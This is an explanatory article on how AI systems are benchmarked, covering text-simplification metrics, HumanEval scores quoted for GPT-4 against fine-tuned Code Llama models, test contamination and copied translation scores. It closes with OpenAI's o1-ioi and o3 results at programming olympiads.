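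The choice of metric changes another of the paper's conclusions, that training matters more than size. Part of the evidence is that the 770-million-weight version of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned T5, scored higher on SARI than the 3-billion and 11-billion versions when tested on ASSET. On LENS, scores rise with size across all five versions of Flan-T5, from 54.8 for the smallest to 66.1 for the largest. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) found that people also rate larger models higher, with a correlation of 0.76, though the test had only 20 sentences and four models.

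One of the researchers then checked 300 outputs by hand, and another validated the labels. They accepted 87.5% of the outputs from OpenAI's models as valid simplifications and 58.6% of those from open models. The percentages imply that only 32 of the 300 outputs came from OpenAI's models, and the paper gives no separate result for MUSS. The check was more useful for judging the metrics. Among outputs from the five systems with the best FKGL scores, 36% contained invented content. Systems with high BERTScores had often copied the source with few changes, so Davinci-002's 85.9 on ASSET may be the result of changing little rather than simplifying well.

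Medical texts were hard for all the models. Even among outputs from top-ranked systems, only half kept the meaning on Med-EASi, compared with 82% on ASSET. More elaborate prompts may not solve this. In research in the *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Text Simplification, Accessibility and Readability* (2025), human raters found that simple prompts could work just as well as prompts that pointed out the medical jargon in a text.

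### Counting the errors of GPT-4 and Control-T5

In *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, Wu and Arase (2024) put much more work into both the prompts and the human evaluation. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and trained their own copy of Control-T5, tuning its settings for each dataset. They wrote 15 prompts for GPT-4 with different instructions and numbers of examples, and for each dataset kept the one with the best SARI score on the validation sentences. The best and worst prompts differed by 8.3 SARI points on Turk, 4.5 on ASSET and 3.6 on Newsela. For each dataset, the best prompt's instruction described that dataset's style.

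Turk and ASSET have the same source sentences but different references. Turk's crowdworkers mainly replaced difficult words, while ASSET's also deleted content and split sentences. Most references in the Newsela test set involve heavy deletion. That test set had 1,077 sentences, more than the Newsela test set in *BLESS*.

Three graduate students, all advanced learners of English, marked errors in 300 outputs per system and dataset. They discussed their labels in eight sessions of about three hours each until they agreed. Three raters also scored every test output for fluency, meaning and simplicity on a scale from 1 to 3. Both systems had nearly perfect fluency scores.

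| Dataset | System | SARI | BLEU | FKGL (school grade) | Outputs with errors, of 300 | Meaning | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turk | Control-T5 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 5.8 | 114 | 2.43 | 2.87 |
| | GPT-4 | 42.9 | 71.5 | 8.3 | 45 | 2.90 | 2.79 |
| ASSET | Control-T5 | 44.9 | 74.5 | 6.3 | 100 | 2.41 | 2.91 |
| | GPT-4 | 47.3 | 59.3 | 7.6 | 64 | 2.88 | 2.69 |
| Newsela | Control-T5 | 38.6 | 23.5 | 4.2 | 115 | 1.16 | 2.97 |
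| | GPT-4 | 41.4 | 13.7 | 5.7 | 73 | 2.66 | 2.82 |

Overall, 20% of GPT-4's outputs contained an error, compared with 37% of Control-T5's. In nearly half of its 215 errors, GPT-4 replaced a word with a harder one, such as "only" with "sole" or "allowed" with "permitted". Control-T5 did this four times. Control-T5's most common error was choosing words that changed the meaning, which it did 176 times, compared with 75 for GPT-4. It also replaced an important name with a pronoun or a vague description 104 times (GPT-4 did so 14 times) and invented or added unrelated content 43 times (GPT-4, 10 times). In one case, it turned a sentence about a couple welcoming a baby into one where the man "gave birth to his wife".

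The error counts understate Control-T5's problem on Newsela because none of the seven error types was deletion. Control-T5 often removed long parts of a sentence and left the rest almost unchanged, which is why its meaning score was only 1.16. It may have learned this from the data, since the human references scored only 1.67. The references may be better than that score suggests. Newsela's editors simplified whole articles, so a detail missing from one sentence may be in the next, but the raters saw one sentence at a time.

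Turk and ASSET show how much the references matter. The source sentences are the same, and on both sets the raters found that GPT-4 kept the meaning better and Control-T5 was slightly simpler. Yet SARI put Control-T5 0.8 points ahead with Turk's references and GPT-4 2.4 points ahead with ASSET's. BLEU gave the opposite winner each time. The outputs were not identical on the two sets, since GPT-4 had a different prompt for each, but the human verdict changed much less than the metrics did. (Wu and Arase treat the SARI scores on Turk as similar, because the difference was not statistically significant.)

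On Newsela, GPT-4 leads the specialist by 2.8 SARI points, while MUSS was ahead of every general model in *BLESS*. The models and test sentences differ, so we can't tell how much the Newsela-style prompt contributed. But GPT-4's best and worst prompts on this dataset differ by 3.6 points, which would be enough to change the winner.

Wu and Arase also checked whether LENS and BERTScore could detect the errors that people had marked. The correlations were close to zero (−0.04 for LENS, and between −0.07 and −0.12 for the versions of BERTScore). The metrics were better at telling good outputs from bad ones overall, but only for the specialist model, Control-T5. BERTScore's correlation with quality was 0.68 for Control-T5 and 0.10 for GPT-4. Excluding Newsela, where Control-T5 failed most visibly, lowered that model's correlation to 0.36. This fits the 2021 finding that metrics work best on poor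 outputs. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) has since provided a collection of human-labelled errors that developers can use to build and test better detectors.

A better system can also lose points for departing from the references. In *Redefining Simplicity* (2025), human judges often preferred GPT-4o's simplifications to human-written ones. A metric that gives the human version the highest possible score can't rank GPT-4o's version above it.

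Simplicity was the one advantage Control-T5 kept on all three datasets. The difference in ratings was small (0.08 to 0.22 on the three-point scale), but its outputs scored 1.3 to 2.5 school grades lower on FKGL. This could matter to beginners, who may not know words like "sole" or "permitted". The raters were advanced learners, so they may not represent the people who need simplification most. Still, a simpler text is of little use to beginners if it changes the original's meaning.

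### TSAR 2025: writing for a chosen reading level

The prompts given to GPT-4 asked for simpler text without naming a level. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that set a target level. Systems had to rewrite paragraphs for readers at A2 or B1 on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a scale of language ability that runs from A1 for beginners to C2. The 100 source texts, at levels B2 and C1, came from the British Council's site for learners of English. English teachers wrote one reference for each text at each target level.

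Twenty teams made 48 submissions, and the organisers scored them with three automatic measures:

- Half of the score depended on reading level. A classifier that the organisers had trained estimated the level of each output, and they calculated the root mean square error (RMSE), which is 0 if every output is at the requested level and 1 if every output is one level off.
- A third depended on similarity in meaning to the teacher's version, according to MeaningBERT, a network trained on human judgements of whether simplifications keep the meaning.
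- A sixth depended on MeaningBERT's comparison of the output with the source.

They combined the three with WMT's AutoRank formula, in which 1 is best. The table shows the winner, most of the specialists, and other entries from the same teams.

| Team and system | Level error (RMSE) | Meaning, against source | Meaning, against reference | AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EhiMeNLP: six general models, prompted | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.845 | 1.0 |
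| Archaeology: Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0.122 | 0.779 | 0.804 | 6.0 |
| Archaeology: Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.265 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 7.6 |
| Archaeology: Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.212 | 0.706 | 0.731 | 11.1 |
| SQUREL: word substitution | 1.153 | 0.979 | 0.819 | 9.3 |
| SQUREL: Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.718 | 0.821 | 0.797 | 10.0 |
| MMU_NLP: small network trained for the task | 1.005 | 0.845 | 0.754 | 13.4 |
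| GPLSI: Flan-T5, fine-tuned | 0.883 | 0.221 | 0.182 | 48.0 |

General models took the top places, mostly by producing many candidates and choosing among them. EhiMeNLP combined GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and three open models with four kinds of prompt, which gave up to 120 candidates per text. It then chose one by estimated reading level and closeness to the source. When the same team used only GPT-5 with two kinds of prompt, its entries scored 4.1 and 5.0. UoL-UPF came second, choosing candidates with minimum Bayes risk decoding and the organisers' classifier.

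A level error of exactly zero is less impressive than it looks, because choosing outputs with the scoring classifier can inflate the result, as with translation metrics. The teachers' simplifications had an error of about 0.6. If every disagreement were by one level, the classifier would have disagreed with the teachers on 36% of the texts (0.6² = 0.36). The winning systems did far better than the teachers on this half of the score, but the gap probably reflects the classifier more than the quality of the writing. The organisers had no money or time for human evaluation, and they suggest that current systems are close to the limits of the automatic metrics.

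Another weakness in the scoring is that a system can rank well while making few changes to the text. SQUREL's word-substitution system hardly changed the texts, judging by a similarity of 0.979 to the source, and its level error of 1.153 was worse than that of either fine-tuned model. It still ranked above both because it scored so well on meaning.

The specialists' poor results leave open whether fine-tuning helps. The competition provided no training set beyond a small trial sample, so teams that wanted to train a model had to find or generate their own data. The fine-tuned Llama models also had only a billion weights. Archaeology's entries come closest to a fair comparison, since all three used the same loop of drafting, feedback on the level and selection. Its fine-tuned 1B model met the requested level slightly more often than the prompted 8B model but lost more of the meaning, much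 as Control-T5 had done against GPT-4. The 1B model's smaller size could explain why it lost more of the meaning.

Reinforcement learning can train a specialist without a large set of paired texts, as SQUREL did with rewards for reading level and similarity to the source. This method needs a reliable scorer, which is hard to build for languages with less data. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scorer trained on 1,101 texts. The target scores came from Textometr, a program that estimates difficulty from features of the text, so the scorer learned to reproduce its scores, including any errors.

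## Open code models and the score they quoted for GPT-4

Code is easier to score than a translation or a simplified sentence because a computer can run the program and check what it does, but comparisons can still go wrong. In August 2023, two groups announced that their fine-tuned code models had beaten GPT-4. The GPT-4 score they quoted was five months old and well below what GPT-4 achieved in newer tests.

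Both groups started from the Code Llama models, which Meta had released days earlier. Phind, a startup that makes an AI assistant for programmers, fine-tuned two versions with 34 billion weights on about 80,000 programming problems with solutions. The training took three hours on 32 graphics processors. Phind reported that the two models solved 67.6% and 69.5% of HumanEval problems, compared with 67% for GPT-4. On 26 August the WizardLM team, from Microsoft and Hong Kong Baptist University, announced WizardCoder 34B with a score of 73.2%. The Decoder reported the claim in *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark*, and its editors later added a score of 82% for GPT-4 to the article.

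### HumanEval and pass@k

OpenAI created HumanEval to test Codex, its early code model. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the 164 problems by hand because Codex had learned from GitHub, where solutions to many existing problems are public (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). Each problem gives the opening line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. On an easy problem, adding 1 to every number in a list, 90% of Codex's attempts were correct, but only 17% were correct when the function had to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list.

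Problems have 7.7 tests on average, and a program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. Comparing programs with a reference solution would not work, because two correct programs can look quite different. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ programs is correct. Generating exactly $k$ programs gives a noisy estimate, so testers generate a larger number $n$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and calculate

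$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ programs from $n$, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Suppose 5 of 20 programs pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. For pass@10, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 programs from 20, and 3,003 of them contain only failures, so the result is about 0.98. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems. (The simpler formula $1-(1-0.25)^{10}$ gives 0.94, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.)

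A high pass@10 or pass@100 is useful only to someone who can test all 10 or 100 programs. A version of Codex with extra training on short functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each, and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to choose the best of 100. When they instead chose the program with the highest average probability per token under the model, which requires no tests, it solved 44.5%.

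The choice of $k$ also changes how far apart two models seem. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists two 34-billion-weight versions of Code Llama, Unnatural and Instruct, with pass@1 scores of 62.2% and 41.5%. At pass@100 they score 95.4% and 93.5%, so Unnatural's lead shrinks from about 21 points to about 2.

### Three scores for GPT-4

The 67% came from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). OpenAI measured it with a zero-shot prompt on the base version of GPT-4, which had only been pre-trained. The GPT-4 in ChatGPT had also gone through preference training, so the figure was not for the model most people were using.

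Two other groups tested the public version of GPT-4. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, report 88.4% from a run in May 2023. The WizardLM team got 82.0% on the day of its own announcement.

| Model | HumanEval, pass@1 (%) | Tested by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, base version | 67.0 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Zero-shot prompt |
| GPT-4, public version | 88.4 | Liu and colleagues, May 2023 | One program, greedy decoding |
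| GPT-4, public version | 82.0 | WizardLM team, August 2023 | OpenAI's interface for developers |
| Phind, from Code Llama | 67.6 | Phind, August 2023 | One program, temperature 0.1 |
| Phind, from Code Llama Python | 69.5 | Phind, August 2023 | One program, temperature 0.1 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 73.2 | WizardLM team, August 2023 | One program, greedy decoding |

Against the newer scores, WizardCoder trails GPT-4 by 9 or 15 points instead of leading it by 6.

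The WizardLM team was open about this. Its announcement, reposted in TheBloke's *WizardCoder Python 34B V1.0*, labels the beaten model "GPT4 (2023/03/15)" and gives the 82.0% in a note. But the team chose its scores inconsistently, comparing WizardCoder with GPT-4's score from March (67.0%) and ChatGPT's from August (72.5%), although OpenAI's March report gave 48.1% for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. With the March scores for both, WizardCoder leads GPT-4 by 6 points and ChatGPT by 25. With the August scores, it trails GPT-4 by 9 points and leads ChatGPT by a single problem.

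In the team's research paper, *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) are more cautious, concluding that their model "still falls significantly behind" GPT-4. They use 88.4% for GPT-4 in their analysis but 67.0% in their main table, and they explain in a footnote that the two figures come from different sources.

Phind's model card mentions only the 67%. Even if that had been the right figure, the weaker Phind model's lead would have been about one problem out of 164. The standard error of a score of 67% on 164 problems is

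$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times0.33}{164}}\approx 3.7\text{ points}$$

Testers can compare two models more precisely than this by looking at which problems each one solved, but a percentage copied from a report doesn't show that.

It is not clear why GPT-4's score rose so much after March. The public version's extra training probably helped, since HumanEval requires following a description. OpenAI may also have improved the model in the meantime, and the prompts were different. The public version has two scores 6 points apart, so a recent figure is not necessarily the right one.

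Both groups followed normal practice in quoting the 67% that OpenAI had published for its own model. OpenAI did the same in its report when it compared GPT-4's 67.0% with a published 65.8% for a system that combined GPT-3.5 with a method called CodeT, which GPT-4 beat by two problems.

### Prompts, temperature and number of samples

WizardCoder's own score also varies. Luo and colleagues got 73.2% with greedy decoding and 71.5% by averaging over 200 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.2. Liu and colleagues got the same greedy score but only 61.6% from 200 programs, even though they reported the best result from four temperatures, which also came at 0.2.

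Sampling at such a low temperature is close to greedy decoding, so a drop of nearly 12 points is surprising. For Code Llama 34B and a Phind model, the scores from Liu and colleagues' two methods differed by no more than 0.3 points. A difference in the prompt, or in how the software extracted the program from the model's answer, seems a more likely cause than random sampling, but this is a guess.

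The two announcements used different prompts. Luo and colleagues put each problem into the template they had used in training, with an instruction to create a Python script for it. Phind's published test code gives the model only the problem, which it continues as if completing a file. A model trained on one format may do worse with the other, and OpenAI's base version of GPT-4 had no training in following instructions.

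The best temperature depends on $k$. For a Codex model with 679 million weights, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. For example, a model that solves a quarter of the problems every time and the rest never would have a pass@1 of 0.25, and so would a model that gets 5 out of 20 programs right on every problem. At pass@10, the first would still score 0.25, but the second would score 0.98.

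Sampling more programs per problem can reverse a ranking. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT scored far higher than the original Code Llama 34B with one sample per problem (69.4% against 52.0%), but slightly lower with 100 (94.0% against 95.0%).

Scores reported for the same benchmark sometimes come from different test sets. Luo and colleagues noticed that their score for StarCoder, another open code model, on the MBPP benchmark did not match the published one. They learned through a personal contact that StarCoder's developers had used a cleaned version with 397 problems instead of 500, so they tested the model again on the full set.

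### More tests for the same problems

A program can pass HumanEval's tests and still be wrong. In one problem, the function must return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted them and then converted the result into a Python set, which does not preserve order. The program passed every original test because its output happened to be in the right order.

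Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to catch such errors. It works in four steps:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and suggests about 30 new inputs for each problem, including unusual cases.
2. A program makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more.
3. The software discards inputs that the problem does not allow. The researchers wrote explicit rules for 83 of the 164 problems.
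4. The software runs each model's program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares the results.

Liu and colleagues extended HumanEval into HumanEval+, raising the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by their count, to 764. ChatGPT helped write the tests and was also one of the models tested, but this probably gave it little advantage because the correct outputs came from the reference solutions.

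The researchers also rewrote those solutions after finding defects in 18 of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. A solution for checking dates was missing a pair of brackets, which made it reject 31 December, and none of the original tests revealed the mistake.

| Model | Greedy, original tests (%) | Greedy, HumanEval+ (%) | Sampled, original tests (%) | Sampled, HumanEval+ (%) |
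|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | | |
| Phind 34B | 71.3 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 62.5 |

(The Phind model in these tests may be a different version from the two in the August announcement.)

With greedy decoding, GPT-4 lost the most points but remained first, and its lead over the Phind model fell from 17 points to 9. Liu and colleagues emphasise that both specialists, Phind and WizardCoder, moved ahead of ChatGPT. Phind's result is convincing because it holds with both greedy decoding and sampling. WizardCoder leads ChatGPT by two problems with greedy decoding but trails it by 8 points with sampling.

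### Leaked test questions

Better tests do not help if a model was already trained on the problems. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways benchmark questions get into training data, which is called contamination. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also fine-tune on datasets that contain similar questions, or deliberately include the questions to raise a score. Paraphrased or translated questions can also contaminate the data, so searching for exact copies will miss some cases.

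HumanEval problems are especially likely to end up in training data, because OpenAI published them on GitHub, where developers of code models get much of their data. OpenAI found about 25% of the problems in GPT-4's training data. Excluding them lowered GPT-4's score from 67.0% to 65.6%. The drop is small, but it would erase GPT-4's narrow lead over CodeT if CodeT's score stayed the same on the remaining problems.

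Both groups behind the August announcements checked their fine-tuning data for test questions. Phind used OpenAI's method to remove them. Luo and colleagues used a method that can catch paraphrases. They found the five training examples most similar to each test problem, asked GPT-4 whether any of them matched it, and removed those that did. Neither check covered the much larger body of text on which Meta had already trained Code Llama.

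Newer benchmarks try to avoid this issue by replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench, from 2024, collects recent programming contest problems and records their publication dates, so testers can use only those published after a model's training cutoff.

HumanEval has also become too easy to separate strong models. GPT-4 failed only 19 of its problems in Liu and colleagues' 2023 run. Two models that both do better than this can differ by only a handful of problems, and changing the prompt can shift a score by more than that.

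### Code models and their general siblings

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested a code model and a related general model in the same way to find out what specialist training adds. With one attempt per problem, a GPT model with 12 billion weights solved none of the HumanEval problems, while Codex, the same kind of model fine-tuned on 100 billion tokens of code, solved 28.8%. Starting from a trained language model made training faster, but the final result was no better than starting from random weights. They suggest this was because the code dataset was so large.

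Luo and colleagues' table of published scores contains two more such pairs. Google's PaLM scored 26.2%, and PaLM-Coder, which has the same number of weights, scored 36.0%. Meta's Llama 2 scored 29.9% with 70 billion weights, and Code Llama scored 48.8% with 34 billion. These scores are also copied, but the differences of 10 and 19 points are too large to dismiss as noise.

WizardCoder started from the Python version of Code Llama, which scored 53.7%. Luo and colleagues took about 20,000 programming instructions and had GPT-3.5 make them harder over several rounds, for example by adding a requirement or including faulty code as a distraction. GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers. Fine-tuning on the resulting 78,000 examples raised the score to between 71.5% and 73.2%. When a version of Code Llama wrote the examples instead, the score was still 70.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on a stronger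 teacher model.

Further training does not help on every test. Code Llama Instruct, which Meta tuned to follow instructions, scored 7 points lower than the original Code Llama on HumanEval (41.5% against 48.8%) but 2 points higher on MBPP.

All of these results date from 2021 to 2023, when specialist training clearly improved a model's code. GPT-4, a general model, still outperformed every specialist in Liu and colleagues' tests. The comparison between Code Llama and its sibling is more useful to someone who already runs Code Llama, but anyone choosing which model to use would need the comparison with GPT-4.

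### Copied scores in translation research

Translation researchers had documented the same problem before these code models existed. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Copying a rival's score was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 did it. Of those papers from 2019 and 2020, 38.5% also concluded that one method was better than another when the systems had used different data.

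BLEU scores are risky to copy because they depend on how the software prepares the text. For example, "bench." and "bench," match only if the software first separates the punctuation from the word, and that match raises the score. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common settings, mostly because of how researchers had split and standardised the reference translations. He released SacreBLEU, a tool that prepares the references in a fixed way.

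Marie and colleagues found an even larger effect. They took one system's Japanese-to-English translations from the 2020 WMT competition and changed only the formatting of the translations and references. The BLEU score rose from 25.5 to 27.8. The competition's top two systems for that language pair were 1.1 points apart, a gap that most papers would have treated as a real difference in quality.

Researchers also can't run a proper significance test against a copied score, because the test requires the other system's actual translations. Marie and colleagues therefore recommend against comparing copied scores. When researchers can't avoid it, they should compute their own scores in exactly the same way as the copied ones, with a tool that guarantees this, and publish what others need to repeat the calculation.

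### How to quote a rival's score

A paper that quotes another model's code score should give the model's version, the test date and whether the model was instruction-tuned. It should also report the prompt, the decoding settings, the number of programs generated per problem and the method for choosing among them. It should specify the exact benchmark, since HumanEval and HumanEval+ have the same problems but different tests, and MBPP exists in more than one size. It should also say who ran the test and whether anyone checked for leaked questions. If the quoted model's answers are available, the comparison should count the problems that only one of the two models solved.

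Anyone who knows of a newer or higher score for a competing model should report it beside the older one in the headline comparison, not just in a note. The WizardLM team had the figures and could have announced that WizardCoder solved 73.2% of HumanEval with greedy decoding, that GPT-4 solved 82.0% when the team tested it the same day, and that OpenAI had reported 67.0% for the base version in March.

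## Competitive programming: OpenAI's contest system and its next general model

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a version of OpenAI's o1 model with extra training and software for programming contests, with o3, the general model that succeeded o1. OpenAI built and tested both systems, so the comparison does not rely on copied scores. Both produce a chain of reasoning before they answer and can run code as they reason. o3 scored far higher, and OpenAI concluded that large-scale training had made the specialist's hand-built software unnecessary.

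OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours over two days to solve six problems worth 100 points each. A program must give the right answers and run fast enough. Each problem has subtasks with their own limits on the input, so a slow or partly correct program can still earn points. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask. A model can write thousands of programs in that time, so it needs a way to choose which 50 to submit.

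### How o1-ioi chose its 50 programs

OpenAI first continued o1's reinforcement learning, with an emphasis on hard programming problems, the language C++ and the IOI's submission format. It then added a selection pipeline similar to that of AlphaCode, a 2022 system that generated about 100,000 programs per problem and submitted 10. The pipeline had five steps:

1. Sample. The model received a separate version of the problem for each subtask and wrote 10,000 programs for each.
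2. Make tests. The model wrote programs that generate random inputs, and others (validators) that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. The software kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the validators accepted.
3. Cluster. Programs that gave the same output on all 256 inputs went into the same cluster.
4. Rerank. A program's score came from a learned scoring function, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the example tests in the problem statement. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it.
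5. Submit. The software took turns among the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the top cluster. It stopped working on a subtask once a program got full marks.

The penalty in step 4 keeps the software from wasting submissions on programs that behave alike. OpenAI set the size of the penalties by simulating the submission process on problems from earlier Olympiads.

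The software also used each solved subtask to rule out candidate programs for the remaining ones. Suppose one subtask allows lists of up to 100 numbers and a harder one allows up to 100,000. A correct program for the harder subtask must also handle short lists. So once the software had solved the easier subtask, it could discard every candidate for the harder one whose output on short lists differed from the solution's.

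### The scores at the 2024 Olympiad

o1-ioi competed live under the contestants' rules. OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems afterwards. The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points.

| System | Submissions per problem | How the software chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | The pipeline | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
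| o3 | 50 | Most thinking, from 1,024 programs | 395.64 |

The 213 points put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile of contestants. The selection pipeline gained 57 points over random choice, while lifting the submission limit gained 206 over the same baseline. The pipeline therefore captured only about 28% of the possible gain, often failing to select good programs that o1-ioi had written.

### What each part of the specialisation added

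OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a competition website that gives its users ratings. These work much like chess ratings. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the chance that A finishes ahead of B is about

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

| System | Rating | Gain over the row above | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 134 | 93 |
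| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the example tests | 2,092 | 285 | 96 |
| o1-ioi, full pipeline | 2,214 | 122 | 98 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 510 | 99.8 |

The extra training raised the rating by 134 points, enough to finish ahead of plain o1 about 68% of the time. The largest gain, more than half of the 541 points between o1 and the full system, came from the simplest step, filtering out programs that fail the example tests. This step needs no specialist model, because anyone can run the tests on any model's programs. OpenAI gives no rating for o1 with the same filter, and o1 might have gained about as much from it.

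### Whether general training beat specialisation

OpenAI developed o1-ioi, a version of o1 for programming contests. Within months, OpenAI's next general model, o3, surpassed it by 510 rating points. The general model also improved on o1 outside contests, scoring 22.8 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI reports no SWE-bench Verified result for o1-ioi.

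o3 was a later model with much more reinforcement learning, so this does not show that specialisation is useless. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have needed a specialised o3, which the paper does not include. The cleanest comparison is between o1 and o1-ioi, which started from the same model, and there specialisation helped at every step.

o3's development also involved programming contests. During training, OpenAI tracked its progress on a validation set made up mostly of easier Codeforces contests. o3 was a general model in the sense that OpenAI made no special version for the Olympiad, but contest programming was clearly one of the skills its developers were trying to improve.

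The Olympiad test also differed in timing. It used a later version of o3 than the Codeforces test, with more recent training data. The contest took place after that version's training cutoff, and OpenAI searched the training data for the problems and didn't find them. A retrospective test still gives developers more freedom than a live one, because they can try several set-ups before reporting a score, and the paper doesn't say whether OpenAI did this.

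OpenAI also sampled many programs from o3, drawing 1,024 for each Olympiad problem and submitting the 50 that had used the most computation. This selection rule is far simpler than o1-ioi's pipeline, but people still chose it. OpenAI doesn't report a score for 50 randomly chosen o3 programs, so the rule's effect is unknown.

OpenAI gave o3 more help on Codeforces, drawing 1,162 programs for each problem, ranking them with a learned scoring function and allowing up to 10 submissions. o3 solved 73 of 102 problems this way. Based on the paper's results for individual problems, submitting 10 randomly chosen programs per problem would have solved about 62 on average. On one problem, the ranking put a correct program first even though only 6 of the 1,162 were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time.

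The rating of 2,724 is therefore for o3 combined with a ranker. OpenAI's conclusion holds in a narrower form. People no longer had to design the clustering and submission rules for o3, but it still benefited from many samples and a way to choose among them.

### How o3 learned to check its own programs

o3 took over part of the pipeline's work by testing its programs as it wrote them. For problems where an answer is hard to verify, it often wrote a second, brute-force program that tries every possibility. Such a program is too slow for the contest but easy to get right, so on small inputs its answers can reveal mistakes in the fast program. In the example that OpenAI printed, o3 generated random strings of the letters "a" and "b", up to four letters long. It ran both programs on them and looked for a mismatch.

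OpenAI writes that such strategies "emerged naturally" from reinforcement learning, but does not describe how. They probably emerged because the model makes many attempts at each problem during training, and the algorithm reinforces those that end in a correct program. Attempts in which the model happens to test its code and fix a bug succeed more often, so training makes testing more likely until the model does it routinely.

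o1-ioi's pipeline also generated small inputs and compared outputs, but it compared the candidates with one another. Several clever programs can share a mistake that a brute-force program would avoid. The pipeline also had to choose among finished programs, while o3 could repair a faulty one before submitting it.

### A hand-built pipeline for an open model

Hand-written selection rules remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied a pipeline like o1-ioi's to gpt-oss-120b, an open general model from OpenAI, without changing its weights. They tested it on the problems of the 2025 Olympiad, where a gold medal required 438.3 points.

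The GenCluster system uses gpt-oss-120b to write 5,000 programs per subtask and clusters them by their outputs. It then runs a tournament in which one program from each cluster plays 10 matches against programs from randomly chosen clusters. The same model judges which program in each match is better. GenCluster takes its 50 submissions from the clusters with the most wins.

| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
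|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Majority vote on outputs | 314.22 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, the rule closest to the one OpenAI used for o3, did worse here than choosing at random. The rule may suit o3 better than gpt-oss-120b, or o3 may have been strong enough to succeed despite it. Selecting programs from large clusters or by majority vote helped little because correct programs are rare on problems this hard. Minimum Bayes risk decoding has the same weakness when most of a model's samples are wrong.

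GenCluster's gain of almost 147 points over random choice came entirely from selection. It also used a lot of compute, with about 7.3 billion tokens for writing the programs and another 7.3 billion for the tournament. The score of 446.75 comes from a single run and is only 8 points above the gold threshold, so a repeat might have missed gold.

### General models in the contests of 2025 and 2026

The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI entered a group of general models in the 2025 Olympiad, none built specially for the contest, and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. Samadi and colleagues list its score as 533.29, well above GenCluster's. OpenAI did not disclose how the system chose its submissions or how much computation it used, so the software around the models may have been elaborate.

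The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams and gives no credit for partial solutions. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's general models together solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would have placed second among the university teams. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed its models could run code but had no internet access.

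*LiveOIBench* tested 34 models, including this generation's, on problems from recent informatics olympiads. GPT-5 did best. It beat most human contestants on average but did not reach the level of the top medallists.

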